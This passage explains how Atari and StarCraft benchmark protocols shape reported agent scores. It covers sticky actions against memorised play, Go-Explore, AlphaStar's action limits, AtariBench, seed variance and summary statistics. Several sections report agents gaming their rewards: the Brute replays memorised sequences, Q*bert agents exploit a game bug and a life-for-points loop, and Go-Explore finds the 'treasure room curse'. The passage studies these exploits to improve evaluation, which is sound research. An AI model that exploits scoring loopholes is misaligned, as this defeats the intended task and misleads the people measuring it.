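To measure how much the older conditions had helped, they trained Rainbow again with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no life signal. They kept the 30-minute limit so they could compare the result with the original. Rainbow's median fell from 4.20% of the record to 2.61%, its mean fell from 24.10% to 17.09%, and it beat one record instead of two.

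The median falls by 1.59 percentage points. The gap between DQN and Rainbow under matching conditions is about 1.8 points, so Toromanoff and colleagues call the two differences comparable. On this measure, an agent tested under the old rules could appear several years more advanced than it was. The effect of the rules looks smaller in relative terms, since the stricter rules cut Rainbow's median by 38%, while going back to DQN would cut it by about three-quarters.

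The experiment does not show which rule mattered most, because all three changed together. Sticky actions alone are unlikely to explain the fall, since Machado and colleagues found they had little effect on DQN. The original paper also reported the best agent found during training, whereas the new figure is an average over ordinary training episodes. The new study used its own version of Rainbow and trained it only once on most games, which adds further uncertainty. The fall is still good evidence that scores from different protocols should not be listed in the same table.

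### AlphaStar's speed of action

Reaction time became a public dispute in January 2019, when DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command many units in real time. It won ten matches against two professionals, TLO and MaNa, and lost one. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* reprinted DeepMind's defence of the conditions, which was that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals, and took 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it observed. That delay is five times as long as DQN's longest wait in Atari.

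These averages did not settle the matter. DeepMind conceded that the program's actions might be more precise than a person's. An average can also miss short bursts during a battle, when speed counts most. Some viewers had understood that the interface limited the program to 180 actions a minute, and asked why it seemed to exceed this for long stretches. Commenters on the blog post *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II* noted that professionals' totals include many clicks that achieve nothing, which is why some tools count "effective" actions separately. If most of AlphaStar's actions were useful, 280 of them could achieve more than a larger number of human clicks.

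In its first ten matches, AlphaStar could also see more of the map at once than its opponents. A new version without that wider view lost the last match, which was played live. One loss is weak evidence about how much the view had helped, but it made the earlier wins harder to interpret.

DeepMind then changed the conditions for a new version of AlphaStar, announced in October 2019. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* post lists a human-like camera view and stronger limits on the program's actions. The accompanying paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explains that StarCraft's designers made the game for players with human physical limits, and that removing those limits "changes the nature of the game". The team therefore limited AlphaStar's actions per minute and kept its peak rate well below human players' peak rate.

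Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that under these rules AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players on the European servers. That puts it among roughly the best 135 players there, though still below the very best. The critics were right that the January matches could not separate AlphaStar's strategy from its speed and vision. AlphaStar still kept most of its strength after DeepMind tightened the limits, whereas the Atari agents were never given an equivalent test.

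### Pausing the game for a vision-language model

Researchers now use the same games to test vision-language models (language models that also accept images). These models take far longer than a fraction of a second to choose a move, so *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) pauses the game while the model computes its response. The model receives written instructions, the current image and short clips of earlier play, then chooses one to ten actions. Each action lasts a tenth of a second of game time, and sticky actions are off.

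Every run lasts 30 seconds of game time, and the game restarts immediately if the model loses its last life. Fu and colleagues count 30 frames as one second. The console drew 60 frames a second, so if the emulator shows every frame, each run is only 15 seconds of play at normal speed.

They chose a fixed window because runs that ended at game over varied more and seemed to depend on the prompt. The evidence is stronger for the difference in variation than for the effect of the prompt. On Demon Attack, the spread between runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 36 points to 14 under the fixed window. When they told the same model to put survival first in Phoenix, its average rose from 178 to 195, which is within the noise of 30 runs. The fixed window also changed the model's average score, which fell from 70 to 41 on Demon Attack and rose from 171 to 198 on Phoenix.

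The test covers 20 games, with ten runs per game for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the models. Fu and colleagues also tested older-style agents, each trained on a single game, in the 16 games for which such agents were publicly available. These agents came first in 14 of the 16. They had practised their one game at length, while the language models had only the instructions and a few clips, so the result reflects current skill and is little evidence of which learns faster.

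The pause favours the model by giving it unlimited time to think, so when it misses the ball, slowness is not the cause. To find out what went wrong, Fu and colleagues showed the models short sequences of images and asked multiple-choice questions about them. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 100% on what was visible, but only from 47% to 74% on which way things were moving. More reasoning did not reliably help. This weakness may already be shrinking, since GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer model that the researchers used to judge failures, answered 93% of the motion questions correctly.

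Other conditions work against the models. A model that commits to ten actions plays for a full second without seeing the result. When Gemini 3 Flash had to choose one action at a time, its Breakout score rose from 3.7 to 4.6, but seven of the eight such comparisons showed no clear difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes stalled in Breakout because it did not press the button that serves the next ball, the same difficulty that Atari agents have without the life signal. It averaged 2.3 points with written notices about rewards and lost lives, up from 1.5 without them. Fu and colleagues deliberately kept the supporting software simple and accept that a better design might raise the scores.

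A high score on AtariBench would show that a model can follow moving objects and choose sensible actions when time is no constraint, but not that it can play at the speed of the game, as people must, or survive into the later levels of a long one. Because the game restarts after the last life is lost, reckless play is also penalized less than it would be in an ordinary game. The results do not rank any model against people, because the comparison includes random play and trained agents but no human players. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.5 points at Breakout and the tester scored 31.8, but the tester had up to five minutes and the model had 30 seconds. A fair comparison would need people's scores from the same 30-second windows, and the researchers would have to decide whether people could pause as well.

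## Games that repeat exactly and agents that memorise them

The original ALE is deterministic, meaning the same actions always produce the same result. An agent can therefore reach a high score by replaying a memorised list of button presses, without responding to the game. Such a score is a poor guide to how well the agent would play if anything in the game changed.

### Why the games repeat

The Atari console has no source of chance, such as a clock that a game could read to get an unpredictable number. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain how programmers worked around this. Some games used a routine that produced a random-looking sequence of numbers. Programmers had to write the first number into the cartridge, so the sequence never changed. But the routine advanced on every frame, even during the title screen. Because people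 take varying amounts of time to start playing, each playthrough began at a different point in the sequence. Other games took their randomness from the player's joystick movements.

A program that plays through an emulator can start on the same frame each time and repeat its inputs exactly, which removes the only source of chance these games had. People can't do this, because five minutes of play is 18,000 frames, and anyone who tried to repeat a whole game would soon press a button a few frames early or late.

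Researchers call a fixed list of actions an open-loop policy, because the screen has no effect on what the agent does next. In a closed-loop policy, the agent chooses each action in response to the screen, as human players do. Both can earn the same score in a deterministic game. But if an enemy arrives slightly late, a closed-loop agent can wait for it, while an open-loop agent carries on with its list and may walk into it.

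### The Brute

Some of the researchers behind ALE wrote an agent called the Brute specifically to exploit determinism. It makes no attempt to interpret the picture. It identifies its situation by the complete history of actions and screens since the game began:

history = action 1, screen 1, action 2, screen 2, … , latest screen

The Brute stores these histories as a tree. The start of the game is the root, and each action it tries creates a branch. For every branch, it records which history came next and how many points the action earned. It then works backwards from the tips of the tree to find the value of each choice:

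value of an action = points it earned + value of the best action that follows

In a deterministic game, an agent can learn the result of an action from one try because every later try would turn out the same way, whereas in a game with chance it would need many tries to learn the average result. The Brute replays the best path it has found so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better path. If a random action at step 200 leads to a higher final score, the Brute follows the new path from then on.

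In 2015, Bellemare and colleagues reported that the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. An agent with no general competence was therefore getting some of the best scores on a benchmark meant to measure it. Machado and colleagues later tested the Brute on five games under a different protocol, averaging scores over the last 100 episodes of training after 50 million frames. The Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but lost on the other three, even though the games had no randomness. On Freeway, where the player scores only by getting a chicken across a busy road, the Brute averaged 1.1 points and DQN averaged 32.2, probably because random actions gave the Brute few successful paths to build on.

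### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues designed sticky actions to defeat memorised sequences without making the games harder for other agents. At every time step, the emulator follows this rule:

action carried out = the new action, with probability 1 − ς

action carried out = the previous action, with probability ς

The stickiness ς is usually 0.25, so a new action takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% and two frames late about 5%. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about six milliseconds. An agent that watches the screen can correct for these small delays, but a memorised list depends on exact timing. If the list changes action 15 times in a second, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75^15, or 1.3%.

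Machado and colleagues then repeated the five-game test with sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

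On Space Invaders, the Brute scores twice as much as DQN in the deterministic game but only about a fifth as much as DQN with sticky actions. Its scores with sticky actions are close to those of random play, which earns 68 points on Seaquest and 148 on Space Invaders in the tables van Hasselt and colleagues reprinted. DQN's average fell by 11% on Asterix, less than the typical spread between its training runs on that game, and its Space Invaders score did not change beyond the noise.

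The test also included an older style of learning agent that relies on hand-designed features of the picture. With sticky actions, its score fell by nearly a fifth on both Asterix and Space Invaders. Machado and colleagues consider the Brute the only agent that sticky actions substantially affected. That is fair, since the Brute lost much more, but the rule can also somewhat lower the scores of agents that do respond to the screen.

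### Other ways of adding chance

DeepMind's 2015 study used random idle starts, in which the agent must do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, before it takes control. Enemies and hazards move during those steps, so a single memorised list of actions no longer works. But the game is still deterministic afterwards, and with only 31 possible starts, an agent can memorise a separate list for each. According to Machado and colleagues, idle starts have no effect in Freeway.

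Human starts begin a test partway through a person's recorded game, which puts the agent in more varied situations. Memorisation still works, because the set of starting positions is limited and the game is deterministic from each one. The Brute only has to grow a branch of its tree for each starting position. Human starts also make scores harder to compare. For example, an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong may be unable to reach the usual maximum of 21 points.

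Replacing some of the agent's choices with random actions defeats memorisation, but it can be harsh. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life with one wrong hop at the edge. Sticky actions are less harsh because the agent can stop pressing before it reaches the edge, and its earlier move is then unlikely to last long enough to carry it over.

The software package OpenAI Gym instead varied how many frames each action lasted. This makes the timing uncertain without changing which action the agent takes. But every action takes effect immediately, so the agent keeps its perfect reaction time. It also cannot respond to anything that happens before the action ends.

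Hausknecht and Stone compared some of these methods in 2015, using two agents whose neural networks had evolved on 61 games. One had evolved in deterministic games and was known to memorise sequences. The other had evolved with a 0.5% chance of a random action at each step. It scored lower in the deterministic games but handled randomness better. The ideal method would lower the memorising agent's scores without affecting the other's.

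Idle starts of up to 499 steps changed the memorising agent's score on every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. They also greatly reduced the scores of the agent that was used to randomness. Taking random actions just 0.5% of the time was enough to cut the memorising agent's scores drastically. Repeating the previous action at random, as sticky actions do, reduced the memorising agent's scores just as much but hardly affected the other agent, so Hausknecht and Stone preferred this method.

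Hausknecht and Stone's result for idle starts is compatible with the view that memorising agents survive them, because the training differed. Their agent had memorised games with a fixed start and met random starts only in the test, whereas an agent like the Brute can train with random starts and memorise a path for each.

### Did DQN memorise its games?

The evidence suggests that DQN, unlike the Brute, did not owe its scores to memorisation. Machado and colleagues trained DQN on 60 games with sticky actions, and it performed worse than in published results on only three: Breakout, Gopher and Pong. If DQN had depended on exact repetition, its scores should have collapsed on many more games, as the Brute's did. Memorisation may not explain the three exceptions either. In Breakout and Pong, the player must get a paddle to the right place in time, and sticky actions make that harder for any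 player.

This comparison shows that DQN can reach similar scores when the game isn't deterministic, though it doesn't rule out some memorisation in the networks that DeepMind tested in 2015. With only five training runs per game, the researchers could also have missed moderate drops in score.

DQN's early tests also included some randomness. According to Hausknecht and Stone, the 2013 version took a random action 5% of the time. At 15 decisions a second, that is one every 1.3 seconds. Their memorising agent was disrupted by a rate of just 0.5%, or at most one random action every three seconds, so an agent that relied on a single memorised list of actions could hardly have earned DQN's 2013 scores.

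Later agents faced less randomness in their tests. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) lists a random-action rate of 0.1%, or about one random action a minute, for three successors of DQN: C51, Rainbow and IQN. None of the published results for these agents used sticky actions. Rainbow may therefore have scored lower under the stricter rules of Toromanoff and colleagues partly because it could no longer rely on memorisation.

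Castro and colleagues tested DQN and Rainbow with and without sticky actions. Sticky actions usually lowered scores somewhat, but Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN. The ranking of more closely matched agents may be less stable. On Seaquest, C51 led by a wide margin under the published settings, while IQN led under the settings that Castro and colleagues recommend. Those settings also changed when a training episode ends and how much the agent explores at random, so sticky actions may not explain the change in ranking.

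### A fault in Q\*bert

Determinism also makes it easier to exploit faults in a game, since some require a perfectly timed sequence of moves. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, came across one in Q\*bert while testing an evolution strategy, a method that improves a neural network by trial and selection. In each round, the program makes 798 randomly altered copies of the network, has each play one game, and combines the 50 best into the network for the next round.

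One of the resulting agents completed the first level of Q\*bert and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out, but the game did not advance to the next level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this an "in-game bug" and do not know what causes it, so the fault could be in the original game rather than the emulator.

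This agent averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, nearly 20 times the human tester's 13,455. Yet 22 of the 30 games ended with a low score, so the average is far above what the agent scored in most games and far below what it scored when the trick worked. The network was the same in every game and only the idle start varied, which suggests that the trick depends on timing. By the usual calculation the agent would count as hugely superhuman, although it did not play well in most games.

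The random starts helped here, but they do not always make a difference. Another network in the same study scored exactly 12,775 points on Q\*bert in all 30 test games.

A different Q\*bert agent exploited the scoring without relying on any apparent bug. It waited for an enemy to come close, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life but earned enough points to win another, so it could keep repeating the cycle. Sticky actions might make this trick less reliable, but they would not remove the reward for it.

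### Go-Explore

Researchers at Uber AI Labs openly used determinism to help train an agent for Montezuma's Revenge, a game on which DQN had scored zero. In *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) reported that the agent averaged over 400,000 points and sometimes passed 2 million. The best earlier method had averaged 11,347.

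Go-Explore begins with a search. The program shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats screens that look the same at this size as one place. It keeps an archive of every place it has reached, and repeatedly picks one, loads a saved copy of the game at that point, and tries random actions from there. When it finds a new place, or a better route to a known one, it saves the route.

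This search uses no neural network and, like the Brute, produces a list of actions. Go-Explore has far fewer situations to search than the Brute because it merges those that look alike, while the Brute treats every history as separate.

Next, a neural network practises the best routes with randomness added. It starts near the end of a recorded route and trains until it can match the recording's score from there. The starting point then moves back a little at a time until the network can play the whole route. The network does not have to copy the recording, so it can improve on it.

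Lehman and colleagues tested their finished networks with random idle starts only, and other researchers objected that they should have used sticky actions. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) then used both random idle starts and sticky actions, in the practice stage and in the final test.

| Average score on Montezuma's Revenge | Idle starts only, 2018 | Idle starts and sticky actions, 2019 |
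|---|---|---|
| Without game-specific knowledge | 35,410 | 43,763 |
| With game-specific knowledge | 469,209 | 666,474 |

Scores went up, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable because the training had changed in other ways. In the version without game-specific knowledge, for instance, each network learned from ten recorded routes instead of four. Still, scores this high with sticky actions show that the finished networks were not simply replaying a list of moves. The version without game-specific knowledge also beat the average of 34,900 that Ecoffet and colleagues cite for human experts, a much stronger baseline than the 4,367 points scored by DeepMind's tester.

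During its search, the other version used hand-written code to read the character's position, the room, the level and the keys from the screen. The finished network still played from the images alone. In its best game, with the time limit removed, it scored 18,003,200 points over 28.7 hours, nearly 15 times the human record of 1,219,200. Ecoffet and colleagues say this meets "the strictest definition" of superhuman performance. The claim is well supported for this game, since they compare the agent's best result with the best human one. However, much of the margin comes from endurance, because every level after the third is nearly identical.

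The search also found a fault known as the treasure room curse. After a certain sequence of actions, the player can stay in the last room of a level indefinitely and keep collecting gems worth 1,000 points each. Of 100 searches run without game-specific knowledge, 57 solved the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used this fault. Ecoffet and colleagues removed such routes before the practice stage so they would not inflate the final scores.

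### Randomness in training or only in testing

Go-Explore still searched in a deterministic game, so the new tests did not settle the whole dispute. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this is legitimate when the goal is a reliable finished agent. Robots, for example, usually learn first in a simulator, which engineers can make deterministic and reset at will. If the finished robot copes with real conditions, it doesn't matter that an early stage of its training had no randomness. They accept that other problems require randomness throughout, such as learning directly in the real world or studying how animals learn, and they suggest a separate benchmark for each kind.

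Go-Explore is difficult to compare with other learning methods. Machado and colleagues had recommended sticky actions for training as well as testing, and some competing methods were trained that way. For example, *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a score of 11,618 on Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions throughout training. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that most of the methods Go-Explore outscored were trained with some form of randomness, so part of its lead could come from easier training conditions.

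Those conditions greatly affect how well some methods perform. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tests BYOL-Explore, an agent that earns an internal reward for reaching situations it predicts badly. It explores Montezuma's Revenge well when the game is largely deterministic. With sticky actions, and with curiosity as its only reward, its exploration "instantly flatlines". Random repeats are always unpredictable, so they can keep attracting a curious agent without teaching it anything. BYOL-Hindsight, a version revised to handle this kind of randomness, explored most of the rooms with or without sticky actions.

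Determinism and saved states are not enough to solve Montezuma's Revenge, though. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that standard planning programs score zero on it even when they can search directly in the emulator, because the game has too many possible situations. Go-Explore's archive of places therefore contributed something beyond access to the emulator.

Deterministic training can also backfire. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of an agent that must cross a busy highway, either through the traffic or by a longer route over a bridge. If the traffic is the same every time, the search will find a way through it and prefer that route because it is shorter. The practice stage will then fail, since no agent can reliably cross that way when the traffic varies. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest keeping a wider range of routes from the search, or training the agent to return to earlier places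 by playing instead of loading a saved state.

The dispute matters less for the comparison with people, because that comparison is about how well the finished agent plays. Go-Explore's networks played from the screen with sticky actions on, so their scores are valid evidence of that skill. Go-Explore's lead over other learning methods is harder to interpret, because the methods trained under different conditions.

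Sticky actions were slow to become standard even in testing. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, notes that many recent studies still relied on idle starts. Its own scores all come from tests with both idle starts and sticky actions.

### When it is safe to turn sticky actions off

AtariBench, the 2026 test of vision-language models, turns off sticky actions to remove a source of randomness. This is harmless if the models have not trained on the test games, because they then have no memorised sequence to replay and have to work out their moves from the instructions and images.

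Exact repetition would stop being harmless if developers trained a model on the test runs, or let it repeat a run and kept the best attempt. Fu and colleagues number their ten runs per game from 0 to 9, so anyone could practise on them. Retesting the specialised single-game agents with sticky actions would show whether any of their lead over the general models depends on exact timing.

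## Random seeds, selected runs and averages across games

When researchers train the same program several times, they get agents with different scores. The published figure depends on how many runs they made, which ones they reported, and how they combined the results from dozens of games.

### Why identical runs end far apart

DQN uses random numbers in training to set the network's starting values, determine when the agent tries a random action, and select the stored experience for each update. The computer generates all of these numbers from one number, called the seed. Repeating a run with the same settings and a new seed shows how much of the first result was luck.

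Small differences early in training can grow because a game-playing agent produces its own training data, unlike an image classifier, which trains on a fixed set of photographs. An agent that happens to enter a new room collects experience there, learns from it and goes back more often. Another agent with the same settings may miss the door and stay in the first room for the rest of the run.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much results varied across 100 runs per task. When they trained an agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to swing up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed while the others learned the task. They also trained DQN on five Atari games, and at the end of training the middle 90% of runs covered about 24% of the score range on average. In their tests of ordinary supervised learning, such as image classification,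 that figure never exceeded 5%.

An extreme Atari case comes from MEME, a DeepMind agent that builds on Agent57 and needs far less training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) trained it six times on each game. On Bank Heist, its average score after a billion frames was 87,793 points, with a standard deviation of 104,612. Scores in this game can't fall below zero, so they can't spread that far evenly on both sides of the average. Two or three enormous scores and low scores in the other runs would give figures like these. Bank Heist also has the reappearing bonus that Toromanoff and colleagues described, so perhaps the agent learned a trick of that kind in only some of the runs.

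The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Here it is 104,612 / √6, or about 42,700 points, nearly half the average. Six new runs could easily average 50,000 or 130,000. This uncertainty matters a great deal when comparing MEME with another agent, but very little when comparing it with the human tester, whose score in the later table is 753.

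### One method that looks like two

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* how easily variation between random seeds can be mistaken for progress. They trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a learning method that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. They made ten runs with identical settings but different seeds, split them into two groups of five, and averaged each group.

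The two learning curves separated and stayed apart. A standard test for a difference between two groups, averaged over the whole of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. By the usual reading, chance would very rarely produce such a gap. If someone had labelled the groups "old method" and "new method", the graph would have looked like good evidence of an improvement.

The p-value exaggerates how surprising the result is. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of these splits will put most of the good runs in one group. Successive points on a learning curve are also closely related, so a test over the whole curve has less independent evidence than it seems to. Even without the p-value, the example shows that five runs per method, a respectable number at the time, can be too few to prevent a large false difference.

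Henderson and colleagues found an even bigger gap between different programmers' versions of TRPO. With networks of the same size, three published implementations averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah. Running one implementation with more seeds cannot reveal this variation, because the code stays the same. A researcher who compares a new method with a poor implementation of an old one can therefore get a convincing but misleading result, however many seeds they use.

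### The best of several runs

Averaging too few runs makes a score uncertain, but as likely to be too low as too high. Reporting the best run always inflates the score. Henderson and colleagues wrote that it was "not uncommon" for researchers to select the top few runs from a larger number.

If the scores of different runs follow a normal distribution, the expected size of the effect is

expected best score = true average + c × standard deviation

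where c depends only on the number of runs. Suppose that a method's true average is 100% of the human baseline and its runs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| Runs | c | Expected score of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 111% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 117% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 123% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 137% |

If only the best of five runs is reported, a method that merely equals the human tester on average appears to beat the tester by 23%. Averaging the best three of the five still adds 11 points. A method whose true average is 80% of the tester's score would have a 58% chance of producing at least one run above 100%. Testing on more games does not cancel the error, because it inflates the score on each game.

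Real scores often don't follow a normal distribution. Tanaka and Mahmood tested their results for PPO and another method on 59 robot-control tasks and found that only about 32% were compatible with one. The others were mostly lopsided or had two peaks. The table is therefore a rough guide, but the effect is limited whatever the shape of the distribution. For five independent runs, the expected best score is at most 1.33 standard deviations above the average.

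Two-peaked results create a different problem, because reporting only the best run hides how often the method fails. If 30% of runs fail, as on the pendulum task, the best of five will almost certainly be a success. The chance that all five succeed is only 17%, so reporting every run would usually reveal the failures.

The best run's score can still be accurate for the agent that earned it. Some of the variation between runs comes from differences in skill between the trained networks, and some from luck in the test games. If the chosen agent were tested again, its expected score would be about 123% if all the variation came from skill, 100% if it all came from luck, and about 112% if each contributed half. A retest can therefore support the claim that this particular agent plays better than the tester, but the claim that the training method produces such agents needs the average over all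 runs.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers can also pick the best result from within a single run. The 2015 team tested saved copies of the DQN network, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training and reported the best one's score. Many later papers did the same. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so picking the best of a hundred usually inflates the score less than picking the best of a hundred separate runs. But each checkpoint plays its own test games, so testing more checkpoints makes it more likely that one will score unusually well by chance.

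Machado and colleagues objected that reporting only the best checkpoint's score also hides instability. On Centipede, an older learning method with hand-designed features reached a high score early in training and then lost most of it. DQN's best score was much lower, but its performance declined less. A table of best scores would show only that the older method scored higher.

A checkpoint chosen for its high score may have been lucky, so one remedy is to test it again in new games and report the second result, as Wang and colleagues did. This removes the luck of the first test, but it still favours methods whose performance peaks and then collapses. Machado and colleagues preferred not to select a checkpoint, and instead averaged the scores from the last 100 episodes of training. They reported this average after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames so that readers could see how fast an agent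 learned and whether it later got worse.

The random actions an agent still takes during training may lower its scores only slightly. Machado and colleagues note that agents in these games tend to do better with a few random actions than with none. A more serious objection is that training can stop at a bad moment. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 seeds each, and estimated the skill of successive versions of the agent from 500 starting positions. They found that the usual ways of choosing which version to report, including taking the last one, could select a version well below the best one reached during training.

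They recommend using separate test episodes to choose a checkpoint, within a limit on computation. Their tasks did not include Atari games, but the same problem arises wherever skill rises and falls during training. Retesting a checkpoint chosen this way is the better measure of how well a finished agent can play. The average at a fixed point in training is safer for comparing training methods, because instability lowers a method's score and researchers have nothing to select.

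### Five ways to summarise eight games

Researchers usually combine an agent's scores across games into one number. Suppose its human-normalised scores on eight games are 10, 40, 60, 90, 110, 150, 400 and 5,000%.

| Summary | How to calculate it | Result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the scores and divide by eight | 732.5% | The scores add up to more than seven times the tester's total of 800% |
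| Median | Take the midpoint of the two middle scores | 100% | The agent beats the tester on about half the games |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | Drop the lowest and highest quarter, then average the rest | 102.5% | The agent is about level with the tester on the middling games |
| Capped mean | Count any score above 100% as 100%, then average | 75% | The agent falls short of the tester by 25 points on average |
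| Games above human | Count the scores above 100% | 4 of 8 | The agent beats the tester on exactly four games |

All five numbers are correct, but a headline based on the mean would give a very different impression from one based on the capped mean. The mean is high because of one game. Without that game's 5,000% score, the mean would be 123%, and doubling the score would raise the mean to 1,357.5% without changing the other four summaries. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that two real agents, M-IQN and DreamerV2, each exceeded 5,000% on James Bond.

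The median has the opposite weakness. If the agent's three lowest scores all fell to zero, its median would still be 100%, and the agent would beat the tester on four games. The IQM would fall to 87.5% and the capped mean to about 61%. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM because it limits the influence of extreme scores but still uses half of the results. They calculate it from individual runs instead of game averages. Five runs on each of eight games would give 40 scores, and the IQM would be the average of the middle 20.

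They also recommend the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. With a target of 100%, it is 100% minus the capped mean, or 25% in this example. Like the capped mean, it suits a claim about reaching human level.

The choice of summary changes the order of real agents. Kapturowski and colleagues compared MEME with the published results of Agent57 and MuZero:

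| Summary over 57 games | MEME | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,087% | 4,766% | 4,998% |
| Median | 1,185% | 1,933% | 2,041% |
| 25th percentile | 478% | 387% | 276% |
| 5th percentile | 119% | 116% | 0% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Games above human | 57 | 57 | 51 |

MuZero has the highest mean and median but ranks last on every other measure. MEME has the lowest mean and median but leads at both lower percentiles, with only a twentieth of MuZero's training. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues describe the same pattern in R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent that beat the tester on 52 games but often learned nothing useful on the others.

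In these results, MuZero scores higher on a typical game, while MEME and Agent57 are more reliable across the whole set. Calling an agent "superhuman at Atari" doesn't make clear which of these is meant.

### The Atari 100k re-analysis

Agarwal and colleagues examined how often published comparisons would hold with a new set of seeds. They used Atari 100k, a test of fast learning in which an agent gets 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. This is close to the human tester's practice time. Most papers on this benchmark reported three or five runs per game, and a few reported ten or twenty.

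"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" describes training five well-known methods 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, which gave 2,600 scores per method. The paper repeatedly draws small sets of these runs, treats each set as a separate study, and calculates the median score across the games. The results varied so widely that two studies with a handful of runs each could easily have reached different conclusions. Some published medians were far above what the method usually achieved, and others far below.

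Some rankings changed as a result. In the original papers, a method called OTR scored higher than DER, a version of Rainbow adapted for learning from little data, but the larger experiment suggested that DER might be better. DER had also ranked below CURL, a method that trains the network to recognise altered copies of the same image. CURL's published score came from a protocol that involved taking a maximum, while DER's did not. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in CURL's way, it did far better than CURL's published result. With both methods scored the same way, the evidence strongly favoured DER. The change of protocol had affected scores more than the real difference between the methods did.

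The median is also biased when there are few runs. Noise changes the order of the games' average scores, so the median from a small study can be too high or too low on average, even if no one selects which runs to report. For SPR, one of the five methods, the expected median with five runs differed from the expected median with 100 runs by about 3 percentage points. By comparison, SPR's average lead over another method, DrQ, was about 8 points.

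Agarwal and colleagues then tested how many runs are needed to detect a known improvement. They compared two sets of SPR runs after raising all the scores in one set by a fixed percentage. With the median, they needed about 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% one. When they made no change, two sets of 100 runs could still appear to differ by 20%. With the IQM, they needed far fewer runs for the same certainty.

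Researchers can rarely do 100 runs on the full benchmark because the computing takes too long. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on more than 50 games, at the standard length, take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 100 runs would take over 20,000 days, so the team looked for ways to report a small number of runs honestly.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" mainly recommends reporting a range instead of a single number, using a method called the stratified bootstrap. Suppose a study has five runs on each of 26 games. For each game, the computer draws five runs at random from that game's results, and the same run can be drawn more than once. It calculates the interquartile mean (IQM) of the scores from all the drawn runs, then repeats the process thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of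 these IQMs is the 95% confidence interval.

In their checks, this worked well with as few as ten runs per game. With three runs the intervals were too narrow, because three results are too few to show how widely a method's scores vary. The intervals also cover only the uncertainty from the seeds, so they would not have exposed the difference in protocol between DER and CURL.

Agarwal and colleagues found similar problems in the standard test with 200 million frames. M-IQN's reported lead over a version of Rainbow was well within the uncertainty, and the intervals for C51 and a slightly improved DQN overlapped considerably, although researchers regarded C51 as much better. The original Rainbow results had come from a single run. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two methods are equally good, and Agarwal and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the difference itself, which readers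 cannot do when a paper reports only the two averages.

### Reporting practice in 2026

Several papers from 2026 follow these recommendations, at least in part. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested an agent called Wayfarer on ten difficult games, with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no life signal. They trained it five times per game and averaged each run over the last tenth of its training, without choosing a checkpoint. They report the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap, each with a 95% interval. In experiments that removed parts of the agent, they made only three runs per game.

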